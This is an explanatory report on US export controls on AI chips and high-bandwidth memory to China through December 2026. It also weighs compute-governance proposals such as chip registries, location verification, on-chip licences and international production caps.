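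On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, with 25 percent going to the United States. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS, which had presumed that it would refuse such licences, now judges each application separately. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above that limit.

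The chips must pass through the United States on the way to China. The government collects a tariff when they arrive, and BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test them. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications to ship the same chips to China from any other country. Chinese buyers also need compliance procedures, including checks on their customers.

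Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Another motive, according to Freed and colleagues' commentary for AI Frontiers, is to give Chinese companies less reason to buy Huawei's chips by letting them buy Nvidia's. In November 2026, Trump was still defending sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

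### The rules in force in December 2026

The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. In the table, "China" also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, except in the second row, which applies only to China and Macau.

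| Product | Destination or user | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| HBM sold on its own, including foreign-made HBM | China | The seller needs a licence |
| AI chips up to about the level of the H200 | China and Macau | BIS judges each export from the United States separately and presumes refusal for shipments from elsewhere |
| More powerful AI chips | China | BIS presumes refusal |
| AI chips | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The seller needs a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller files reports |
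| AI chips | Data centres anywhere that supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | The seller needs a licence, and BIS judges each case separately |

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 Blackwell chips, which fill about four racks. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Operators that already supplied this much capacity have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

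Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the data-centre rule does not cover HBM. This makes little difference, since a data centre can't use an HBM stack without a processor. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips also keeps its worldwide scope. The 2024 rule includes a temporary licence that lets companies send HBM through factories in China, mainly for products that customers elsewhere will use. This licence is due to expire on 31 December 2026.

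Law firms differ on which countries are on the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the five that BIS named, most likely because the November rule also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. That rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

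Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer qualifies for an exception. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced this presumption, and the November rule left fewer ways to overcome it. Designers headquartered in some countries, including Israel, now need individual approval from BIS.

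### Chinese purchases before and after the deadline

BIS issued the HBM rule on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until 31 December to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month. That was almost 8 percent of the world's HBM revenue for the year.

Officials had signalled for nine months that a rule was coming. Freed and colleagues report that Huawei and Baidu, the Chinese internet company, used that time to stockpile another 6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung.

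Epoch AI describes a collapse in Chinese demand after the deadline but doesn't quantify it. Subtracting the purchases of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from its totals for HBM sales gives an upper limit on Chinese spending, since the remainder covers all other buyers, including every Chinese company. That remainder fell by about 40 percent, from about $5.9 billion in 2024 to $3.5 billion in 2025, while the market nearly doubled.

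These remainders are rough because a small error in either total changes them greatly. The four American companies would have taken a larger share even without the ban, since they were making many more chips with more memory in each. But the timing suggests that the ban also had a large effect. The share of HBM going to everyone else fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 15 percent in the next quarter, the first in which the ban applied.

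### How far HBM limits Huawei

Freed and colleagues estimate that the 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each of which uses eight stacks and has about the same memory bandwidth as an H100. This estimate assumes that packaging never fails. For chips with Chinese-made HBM, they assume that only 70 percent of packages work. At that rate, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.1 million chips.

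Huawei shipped about 3 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 135,000 H100-equivalents. If a 910C counts as one H100-equivalent, Huawei would take about two years to make 1.1 million of them at that pace. A shortage of HBM therefore probably didn't restrict Huawei much in 2025, but it could from 2027, or sooner if Huawei expands production or if other Chinese companies hold much of the HBM stockpile.

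Huawei will then depend increasingly on Chinese suppliers, above all CXMT. The commentary's best guess is that Chinese companies can make about 7 million stacks in 2026. (It calls them dies, but its arithmetic works only for whole stacks.)

7 million stacks × 0.7 ÷ 8 stacks per chip ≈ 610,000 AI chips

That is slightly above Huawei's annual pace in late 2025, but only about 3 percent of the 18 million H100-equivalents a year that all designers combined were shipping. The authors call their estimate highly uncertain. If it is about right, Huawei can maintain its output under the HBM rule but cannot grow nearly as fast as its American competitors.

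### Gaps in the HBM controls

Judging by the 7 million HBM stacks, the month between announcement and deadline did more damage than any other gap in the controls. Freed and colleagues want BIS to give almost no notice of future controls, even if that means less support from allied governments. This would also have a drawback for officials, because companies would have less time to work out which products a rule covers before it takes effect.

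The commentary's other main concern is equipment. The 2024 rules cover foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American technology, which in practice means nearly every machine made outside China. But they exempt companies from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls, so Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Chinese factories can use these to make more advanced DRAM than the machines normally allow, though more slowly and with more defects.

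The rules also don't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly and makes the stack thinner. Manufacturers will probably need hybrid bonding for future generations of HBM.

BIS added 140 companies to its Entity List in December 2024, which stops American companies from supplying them without a licence. It left out CXMT after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earned 45 percent of its revenue in China. CXMT is on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military, but that list mainly limits the Pentagon's own purchases. As CSIS notes, CXMT still faces BIS's restrictions on equipment for advanced DRAM, but these depend on what a factory makes, so a seller has to know what CXMT will do with each machine.

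The H200 decision opened another way for HBM to reach China. The unsold H200s that Nvidia reportedly held at the end of 2025 contained about 99 million gigabytes of HBM. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 held 112 million gigabytes, assuming 16 gigabytes each, a common size for older stacks. Selling all those H200s to China would have delivered nearly as much memory as the rush before the deadline, and of a newer generation. Huawei couldn't easily use this memory in its own chips, but its customers would have less need to buy from Huawei.

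### Diverted chips and rented computing

Nvidia can check who buys from it, but many of its chips then go to server makers, resellers and small cloud companies. In 2026 American prosecutors pursued criminal cases over Nvidia chips that allegedly reached China without a licence. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes a controversy around the server maker Supermicro and the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion in servers through intermediaries.

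At the price of a B300 rack, that sum would buy about 60,000 GPUs, with roughly as much computing capacity as Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025, although the servers may have contained older chips. The allegations show that a rule on the chipmaker needs further checks on the companies that resell or install its chips, though they don't show that Nvidia broke the rules. BIS has limited means to check those companies. The president's budget request of $303 million for the agency was a 60 percent increase from about $190 million a year.

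Renting AI chips in other countries gave Chinese companies an apparently legal alternative. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule responds to this. BIS now says its 2023 rule had already banned such arrangements, but Morrison Foerster considers this open to dispute.

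Access to computing capacity is harder to control than access to memory. A stack of HBM is useful only to the few companies that can package it with a processor, but anyone with an internet connection can use a rented GPU. BIS therefore has to rely on data centres to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese supply?

Critics of the HBM rule argue that it gives Chinese memory makers a protected market. Suppose Samsung would sell a stack for $200 and CXMT spends $300 to make one. As long as Huawei can buy from Samsung, CXMT can't sell its stacks at a profit. After a ban, Huawei will pay more than $300 if the finished chip is valuable enough. CXMT then gains a large customer and the experience it needs to lower its costs.

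CXMT's growth seems at first to support this argument. Counterpoint Research estimates that its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later, which implies that its quarterly revenue grew from about $2 billion to $17 billion. If its prices rose as much as the industry average, its output roughly doubled. The increase was smaller if Counterpoint's 2025 figure was too low, as its first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was.

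But most of this revenue comes from conventional DRAM, which Samsung, SK hynix and Micron may still sell in China, so the HBM rule didn't remove CXMT's competitors from that market. The worldwide shortage is a better explanation, since it raised the price of everything CXMT could make and left many buyers short of memory. In December 2025 CXMT applied to list its shares in Shanghai and raise 29.5 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, for production lines and new technology. By late 2026 its quarterly revenue was four times that sum.

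CXMT has also gained some support in the United States because of the shortage. CSIS reports that Apple has argued for limited use of Chinese memory in consumer products, and that lawmakers say other American technology companies are considering it too. One proposal would allow Chinese chips only in products sold in China. The three large memory makers oppose letting Chinese suppliers in.

HBM is the better test of the critics' argument, and the evidence is mixed. Huawei announced plans for its own HBM in September 2025, nine months after the ban. In early 2026 CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first produced in 2016, and was reportedly skipping a step to develop HBM3. Even HBM3 would leave it three to four years behind. The ban gave both companies more reason to hurry, but China had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so they would probably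 have developed HBM anyway, though more slowly.

How much a protected market helps CXMT depends on the equipment controls. Without more machines, CXMT can't make many more stacks, even if it can sell every one. According to an analysis cited by Freed and colleagues, CXMT has probably stockpiled enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, but would then struggle to expand production or make newer generations. If CXMT's output keeps growing quickly in 2028, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view and against the equipment controls.

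### Supplier concentration and American leverage

The ban on HBM sales to China worked because the foreign direct product rule extended it to the two Korean suppliers, Samsung and SK hynix. A rule that applied only to American companies would have done little, since Micron had about 21 percent of the HBM market in 2025 and the Korean companies could have replaced its sales to Chinese customers. Concentration made the ban much easier to enforce, because BIS had only three sellers to watch and no fourth company could supply modern HBM. Concentration also made the stockpiling easier, because a single company could deliver 7 million stacks in a month.

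Lithography shows that concentrated supply alone doesn't ensure strict US export controls. The supply of immersion lithography machines is at least as concentrated as that of HBM, with ASML and the Japanese company Nikon making nearly all of them. The United States still exempted Dutch and Japanese companies and relied on their governments to restrict sales. It had the legal means to go further, and Freed and colleagues suggest withdrawing Japan's exemption as a last resort. But going further would damage relations with allies whose cooperation the United States also needs on servicing, spare parts and future controls.

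American jurisdiction over AI chips was never much in doubt. American companies designed about 97 percent of the computing capacity shipped in late 2025, and the government could restrict their sales to China directly. The later changes for the H20 and H200 were political choices and don't show that the rule was unenforceable. Resale and rental are harder to control because chip ownership is much less concentrated than chip design, so the United States relies on pressure. BIS has warned countries that they could face import restrictions or tighter limits on their own chip purchases if they tolerate evasion.

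Because of the shortage, complying with the HBM rule also cost the Korean companies little. American demand for HBM was about to outgrow supply when the ban began, and by the end of 2025 all three makers had sold out without Chinese customers. Tokyo Electron, by contrast, had no other customers who could replace the 45 percent of its revenue that came from China, so Japan fought for an exemption. If the HBM ban had come during a slump like the one in 2023, South Korea would have had much the same reason to fight for Samsung and SK hynix.

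## Proposals to govern AI through the few companies that make its chips

Export controls restrict who can buy AI chips. Some researchers want governments to also use the same few suppliers to find out who is training powerful AI models, influence who gets computing capacity, and stop training that breaks the rules. Rules for either TSMC or the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would cover about 97 percent of new AI computing capacity, while rules for Nvidia, AMD and Intel would cover about 71 percent. But suppliers know little about what happens to a chip after they sell it, and rules for new chips would not affect those already in data centres.

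### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone who has a dataset, program or trained model can share copies of it at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so governments have more ways to control them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) bases its case for compute governance on four properties of compute. Compute is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how much computing a chip does. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacturing and the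 most advanced lithography machines.

The amount of compute that goes into training a model is:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilization × seconds

Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. 10,000 H100s, each with a theoretical top speed of 1,980 trillion operations a second, would pass this threshold in about 15 days if they reached 40 percent of that speed in practice.

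Sastry and colleagues argue that control of compute can give governments three capacities. Visibility means knowing who develops and uses advanced AI, for example from a chip registry or from cloud companies' reports. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems and how fast. Enforcement means making developers follow the rules, for example by limiting the links between chips so that nobody can join too many into one system. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable.

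### What concentration contributes

Ansari bases the argument on the first three properties and treats concentration as a temporary condition that makes hardware rules practical. Even if a thousand companies made AI chips, a large data centre would draw as much power, and inspectors could still count its operations. But a buyer refused by one company could go to another, and a government would need honest reports from all thousand to compile a complete list of new chips.

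Concentration in chip supply makes a refusal to sell effective and a full count of new chips feasible. It doesn't help a government learn what a customer does with a chip or where the chip goes after a resale.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks: bringing new chips under control, finding undeclared existing chips, and preventing misuse of the chips under control. Their approach to new chips relies on concentrated production. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether, because only a handful of factories make AI chips and HBM. Finding undeclared chips would also become easier, but only because no new ones would reach hidden sites.

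### How much new capacity each duty would reach

The share of new chips that a rule covers depends on which companies it applies to. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates of each chip designer's share for the last quarter of 2025, including 66 percent for Nvidia and 5 percent for AMD.

| Companies with the duty | Number | New capacity reached | What the duty misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Intel | 3 | About 71% | Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips |
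| The same three, Google and Amazon | 5 | About 97% | Huawei's chips |
| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | 3 | About 97% | Chips with Chinese or stockpiled HBM, or none |
| TSMC | 1 | About 97% | Chips from other foundries |

Intel adds almost nothing to the first row. The 71 percent figure could be from about 64 to 75 percent, mainly because Google's shipments are uncertain. The other figures are less sensitive to that uncertainty because they include Google's chips. All four figures are slightly too high for the whole world because Epoch AI tracks only the largest designers.

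The suppliers also know different things. TSMC knows how many processor dies it made and, where it does the packaging, how many finished chips came out. An HBM maker knows how many stacks it delivered. Neither necessarily knows which data centre will use the chips. Nvidia knows its direct customers, but these may be server makers. A reporting duty on TSMC would be best for counting chips, while one on designers would be better for identifying their direct customers. To learn who uses the chips, a government would still have to ask data centre operators.

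### A registry from factory to data centre

Sastry and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips among their examples, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare have one. It could work like this:

1. The foundry reports how many processor dies it has made, and the HBM makers report how many stacks they have delivered.
2. The packaging company gives each finished chip an identity number and reports the packages that failed.
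3. The designer records the first buyer, and every later seller records the next one.
4. The data centre confirms that it has installed the chip, and inspectors check a sample.
5. The owner reports when it moves, sells or scraps the chip.

Officials can check reports from several companies against one another. Suppose the HBM makers deliver 8.42 million stacks, each chip needs eight, and 95 percent of packages work. The chip designers should end up with about 1 million chips. If they report 950,000, then either 50,000 chips are unreported or the memory for them is still in storage.

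This check is only as accurate as the packaging figure. If 94 percent of packages worked instead of 95, there would be about 10,500 fewer chips, enough to fill a large data centre. The registry would therefore need an actual count of failed packages and proof that they were destroyed.

Inspections of data centres can be fairly cheap if the inspectors choose chips at random. If an operator has secretly sold a share d of its chips, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is:

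chance of detection = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5 percent of a site's chips were missing, checking a random sample of 60 would reveal the theft 95 percent of the time, regardless of the site's size. If only 0.1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance of finding out. Random checks would therefore catch most large diversions but could easily miss small ones repeated at many sites.

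### Checking a chip's location

A location check can tell officials that a chip has moved before an inspector visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than:

distance in kilometres = 200 × milliseconds ÷ 2

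If a chip answers a server's message in 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of that server. A slow network makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can speed up the signal to make it seem closer. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, because otherwise a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer near the server to answer for it.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify a building. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), CSET also found in September 2026 that location signals were the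 cheapest way to track chips.

There is disagreement over whether chip tracking is ready for use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking, says that prototypes already run on H100s. It argues that companies can't reasonably demand proof at a global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

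On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they can show the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. The software runs on the servers and sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and Rubin chips, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location partly from communication delays.

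Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 1.5 percent of the about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Even a correct location doesn't reveal who is renting the chip.

### Meters and licences inside the chip

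A meter would count the operations a chip performs, and a licence would set how many it may perform before it needs a new licence. An H100 with a licence for 2 × 10²¹ operations could run for about a month at 40 percent utilization. A smuggled chip would stop working once its licence ran out, whereas a location check can only show that the chip is missing.

One of the three designs Ansari describes, proposed by the researcher James Petrie, spreads small security blocks across the processor. Each block checks the licence and can switch off part of the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks to disable the system, but the blocks have no protective casing.

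The second design puts one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but a single successful attack would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The third uses counters already in the H100. It would be the cheapest, but engineers built those counters to find faults, not to stop owners from falsifying the readings.

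Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Five of them monitor how operators use compute:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Ready | Omit data centres that developers own |
| Software that recognises AI training | Ready if operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among providers |
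| Power measurements | Ready for rough detection | Scientific simulations can look similar |
| Meters on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Programs that recognise AI training have reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, but they are less useful when training jobs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training and the program is right about 95 percent of both training and other jobs, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. About five out of six alarms would be false, so inspectors would need more evidence before acting on one.

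The on-chip mechanisms that a treaty would need most are also the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began in early 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then.

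### The American chip-security bills

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved three bills for inclusion in the annual defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported from unnamed sources that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but this one had not yet become law, and its final text was not public.

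| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips abroad | Cleared for the defence package |
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access | Cleared for the defence package |
| Match Act | Restrict more chipmaking tools, after talks with allies | Cleared for the defence package |
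| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license the rental of computing power | Passed the House as a separate bill |

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports the House vote on the Remote Access Security Act. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

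The Chip Security Act comes closest to a registry. It dates from May 2025, and the House version cleared its committee 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. His version would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the chips.

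Huizenga's text lets the department choose the method. Acceptable methods include inspections, location signals, and statements from reliable American companies that all chips are accounted for. The department would have to report on the options within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. The original bill allowed 180 days, according to a BillTrack50 summary.

The text would not require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or features that could disable it. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, so the record could not become a complete registry. Foundries such as TSMC would not have to build tracking into chips that others design, though the department could still ask TSMC for information. The lawmakers placed the main duty on designers, who know their customers better.

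Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. An operator who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill the gaps, and the sampling formula no longer works. The department could fix this in its rules, because the bill does not forbid surprise visits.

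The bill is also milder than what Foster first wanted. In May 2025 he told Reuters that regulators should both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. He now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require a valid licence before an advanced chip could run.

### An international limit on production

An international agreement would go further than any of these bills, because it could restrict how many chips exist. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production. Ansari describes one of the two as a framework for a global "pause button", with limits on each chip's operations, licences and registries. A full agreement might proceed as follows:

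1. Member countries declare their existing AI chips and move them into monitored data centres.
2. They set a limit on new production and track every chip from the factory to one of these data centres.
3. They normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.
4. They halt production at any factory that inspectors can't track.
5. Inspectors watch how the chips are used. They measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computing jobs to see whether the results match.

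If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient for chips under control, and they think tracking production would work with today's supply chain. They deliberately leave legal, commercial and political obstacles out of their assessment.

Because so few companies make AI chips, an agreement to govern AI through the chip supply would need the help of fewer governments. These include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, South Korea, home to two of the HBM makers, and the Netherlands, home to ASML. But any of these governments could block the agreement, and China could keep producing chips outside it.

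A production limit could increase the chip companies' profits. Suppose the members cut chip output by 20 percent and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. The price would rise by about 56 percent, so the companies would earn 25 percent more revenue from fewer chips. Governments could collect some of that money by selling production permits. If they gave the permits away, the companies would have a strong financial interest in keeping the limit in place, whether or not it improved safety.

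### Chips already sold

A registry of new chips would soon cover most computing capacity if production keeps growing fast. Let g be the number of times larger the stock of computing capacity becomes in a year. If owners retire few chips, the new ones make up this share of the stock after t years:

new chips' share = 1 − 1/gᵗ

If capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70 percent of the capacity at the end of that year is new (2.3 ÷ 3.3). Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 point to somewhat slower growth. Shipments in the last quarter raised the stock by about 29 percent, to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, a pace that would multiply it by 2.8 in a year.

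| Growth in a year | New chips' share after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 91% |
| 2.8-fold | 64% | 87% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 75% |
| 1.2-fold | 17% | 31% |

Epoch AI also says that chips shipped in the last two years would make up a large majority of the stock even if none had ever worn out, and that retirements have probably had little effect on the total.

If an agreement held growth to 20 percent a year, as in the last row of the table, old chips would still make up 83 percent of capacity after one year and 69 percent after two. A production limit would therefore depend much more than a registry alone on owners declaring the chips they already have, because without a limit, faster growth would make those chips less important sooner.

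Old chips also remain useful as their share of the total stock falls. The 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 would make up 30 percent of the stock after a year of 3.3-fold growth, but they could still fill 2,000 data centres with 10,000 each. By the earlier calculation, each data centre could train a model above the EU threshold in about two weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the figures probably measure computing capacity, not physical chips. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners held about 1.1 million, and smaller companies or unknown owners held 3.4 million. Epoch AI had found the buildings that housed only 15 percent of the total, but it had searched only for large sites and used public sources.

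Governments could find more hidden chips, since they can demand sales records and tax documents. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mostly by spotting their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might report them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

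### Custom chips and Chinese suppliers

Ansari argues that the period when concentrated manufacturing makes hardware rules practical is ending. Custom AI chips weaken a rule that applies only to Nvidia, AMD and Intel. If Google's and Amazon's combined share of new capacity rose from 27 to 40 percent, with the gain coming entirely from those three companies, the rule would cover 58 percent of new capacity instead of 71. But a rule on TSMC or the HBM makers would lose no coverage, because the custom chips need the same factories and memory.

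Chinese suppliers are a more serious problem for every kind of rule. Huawei's share is still small, but if it had chips to spare, it could supply a buyer that all other suppliers had refused. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips in the next few years. But China's factories are not secret, and if China declined to join an agreement, better inspection would not bring them under it.

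Huizenga's text accounts for part of this problem. The Commerce Department would compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year. It could waive the tracking rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department had no other adequate way to deal with a large supply of untracked foreign chips. The waiver would protect American sales, but it would end tracking just when an alternative supplier had made it less effective.

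### More efficient training

Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less compute. Sastry and colleagues list this among the limits of their proposal, along with specialised models that are dangerous but need few chips. Ansari adds distributed training, in which a developer spreads one job over many sites so that no single site looks large.

Suppose the compute needed for a certain dangerous ability halves every year. A job that takes 10,000 H100s for 15 days would need only 625 after four years. Three or four racks of Blackwell chips could supply that much compute. They would fit in an ordinary office building and be far too small for satellites to find. The training would also use well under 10²⁵ operations, so a fixed threshold at that level would miss the model.

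The efficiency gains also help the largest developers, who would usually reach a new ability first because they would have the same algorithms and far more chips. Rules on large clusters could then give governments some years to prepare before others could reproduce that ability cheaply. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules and regularly reviewing the list of controlled technology. Lowering the threshold to follow every efficiency gain would eventually bring universities and small companies under inspection, so compute governance probably works better as a way to gain time than as a permanent barrier.

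### The suppliers' power over the rules

A government that depends on a few companies to enforce its rules also gives those companies influence over the rules. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence package. The bill would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

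Nvidia may gain more lasting influence from the information it holds than from lobbying. Officials have to ask Nvidia whether its chips can be tracked, and Foster's account suggests that the company's private answer differed from its trade association's public one. Nvidia also runs the service that collects the data from Fleet Intelligence. Depending on which readings customers must share, Nvidia might learn how busy their chips are, which would be valuable because it also decides who gets the next delivery.

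Nvidia's influence has limits. By December 2026, three bills restricting chip sales had survived the negotiations, and Nvidia had accepted tracking for some customers. Independent landmark servers and government access to the original data would further reduce dependence on Nvidia. Requiring several suppliers to report would also let officials compare their reports, as in the count of HBM stacks.

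### Abuse and the cost for newcomers

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could invade people's privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. A registry's operator would know where nearly all of the world's AI capacity was and who owned it. Four of the eight treaty proposals include kill switches that can disable smuggled chips. Whoever controlled these switches, including a thief who stole the signing keys, could also disable the chips of a political opponent or of an allied country in a trade dispute.

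They suggest covering only industrial amounts of compute, using technology that reveals as little as possible, and reserving these controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. They also want legal procedures that limit what officials may do. These safeguards would protect small users well, but they would do less for a large company or a foreign country that distrusted the system's operator. Who controls the system would therefore be a central question in any treaty.

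Fixed costs are another problem, because they can help protect large companies from competition. If a tracking system cost $50 million to design and test, that would be $10 a chip for a company that sells 5 million chips and $2,500 a chip for a new company that sells 20,000. A shared open-source system would remove much of this difference, and Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department set different requirements for different companies.

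### Competition policy and control

American antitrust policy and export controls are already in tension. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia unfairly shuts out competitors, while the Commerce Department finds its export controls easier to enforce because there are so few suppliers. If antitrust policy brought more companies into the market, Commerce would have more suppliers to monitor.

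The conflict is limited because the market could become much more competitive and still have few suppliers. If Samsung and Intel each took a quarter of TSMC's AI business, the HHI of that market would fall from nearly 10,000 to 3,750. Officials would then have to collect reports from three foundries instead of one, which would not be much of an obstacle. Six HBM makers would also be few enough to inspect, and if they had equal shares, their market would have an HHI of 1,667, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

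A new supplier's location matters more than the number of suppliers. A fourth HBM maker in Japan or the United States would lower prices and fall under much the same rules as the other three. If China's CXMT became the fourth maker of modern HBM, it could sell to buyers that the others had to refuse. A government that wants both cheaper memory and effective controls therefore has a reason to help new suppliers in countries that would enforce those controls.

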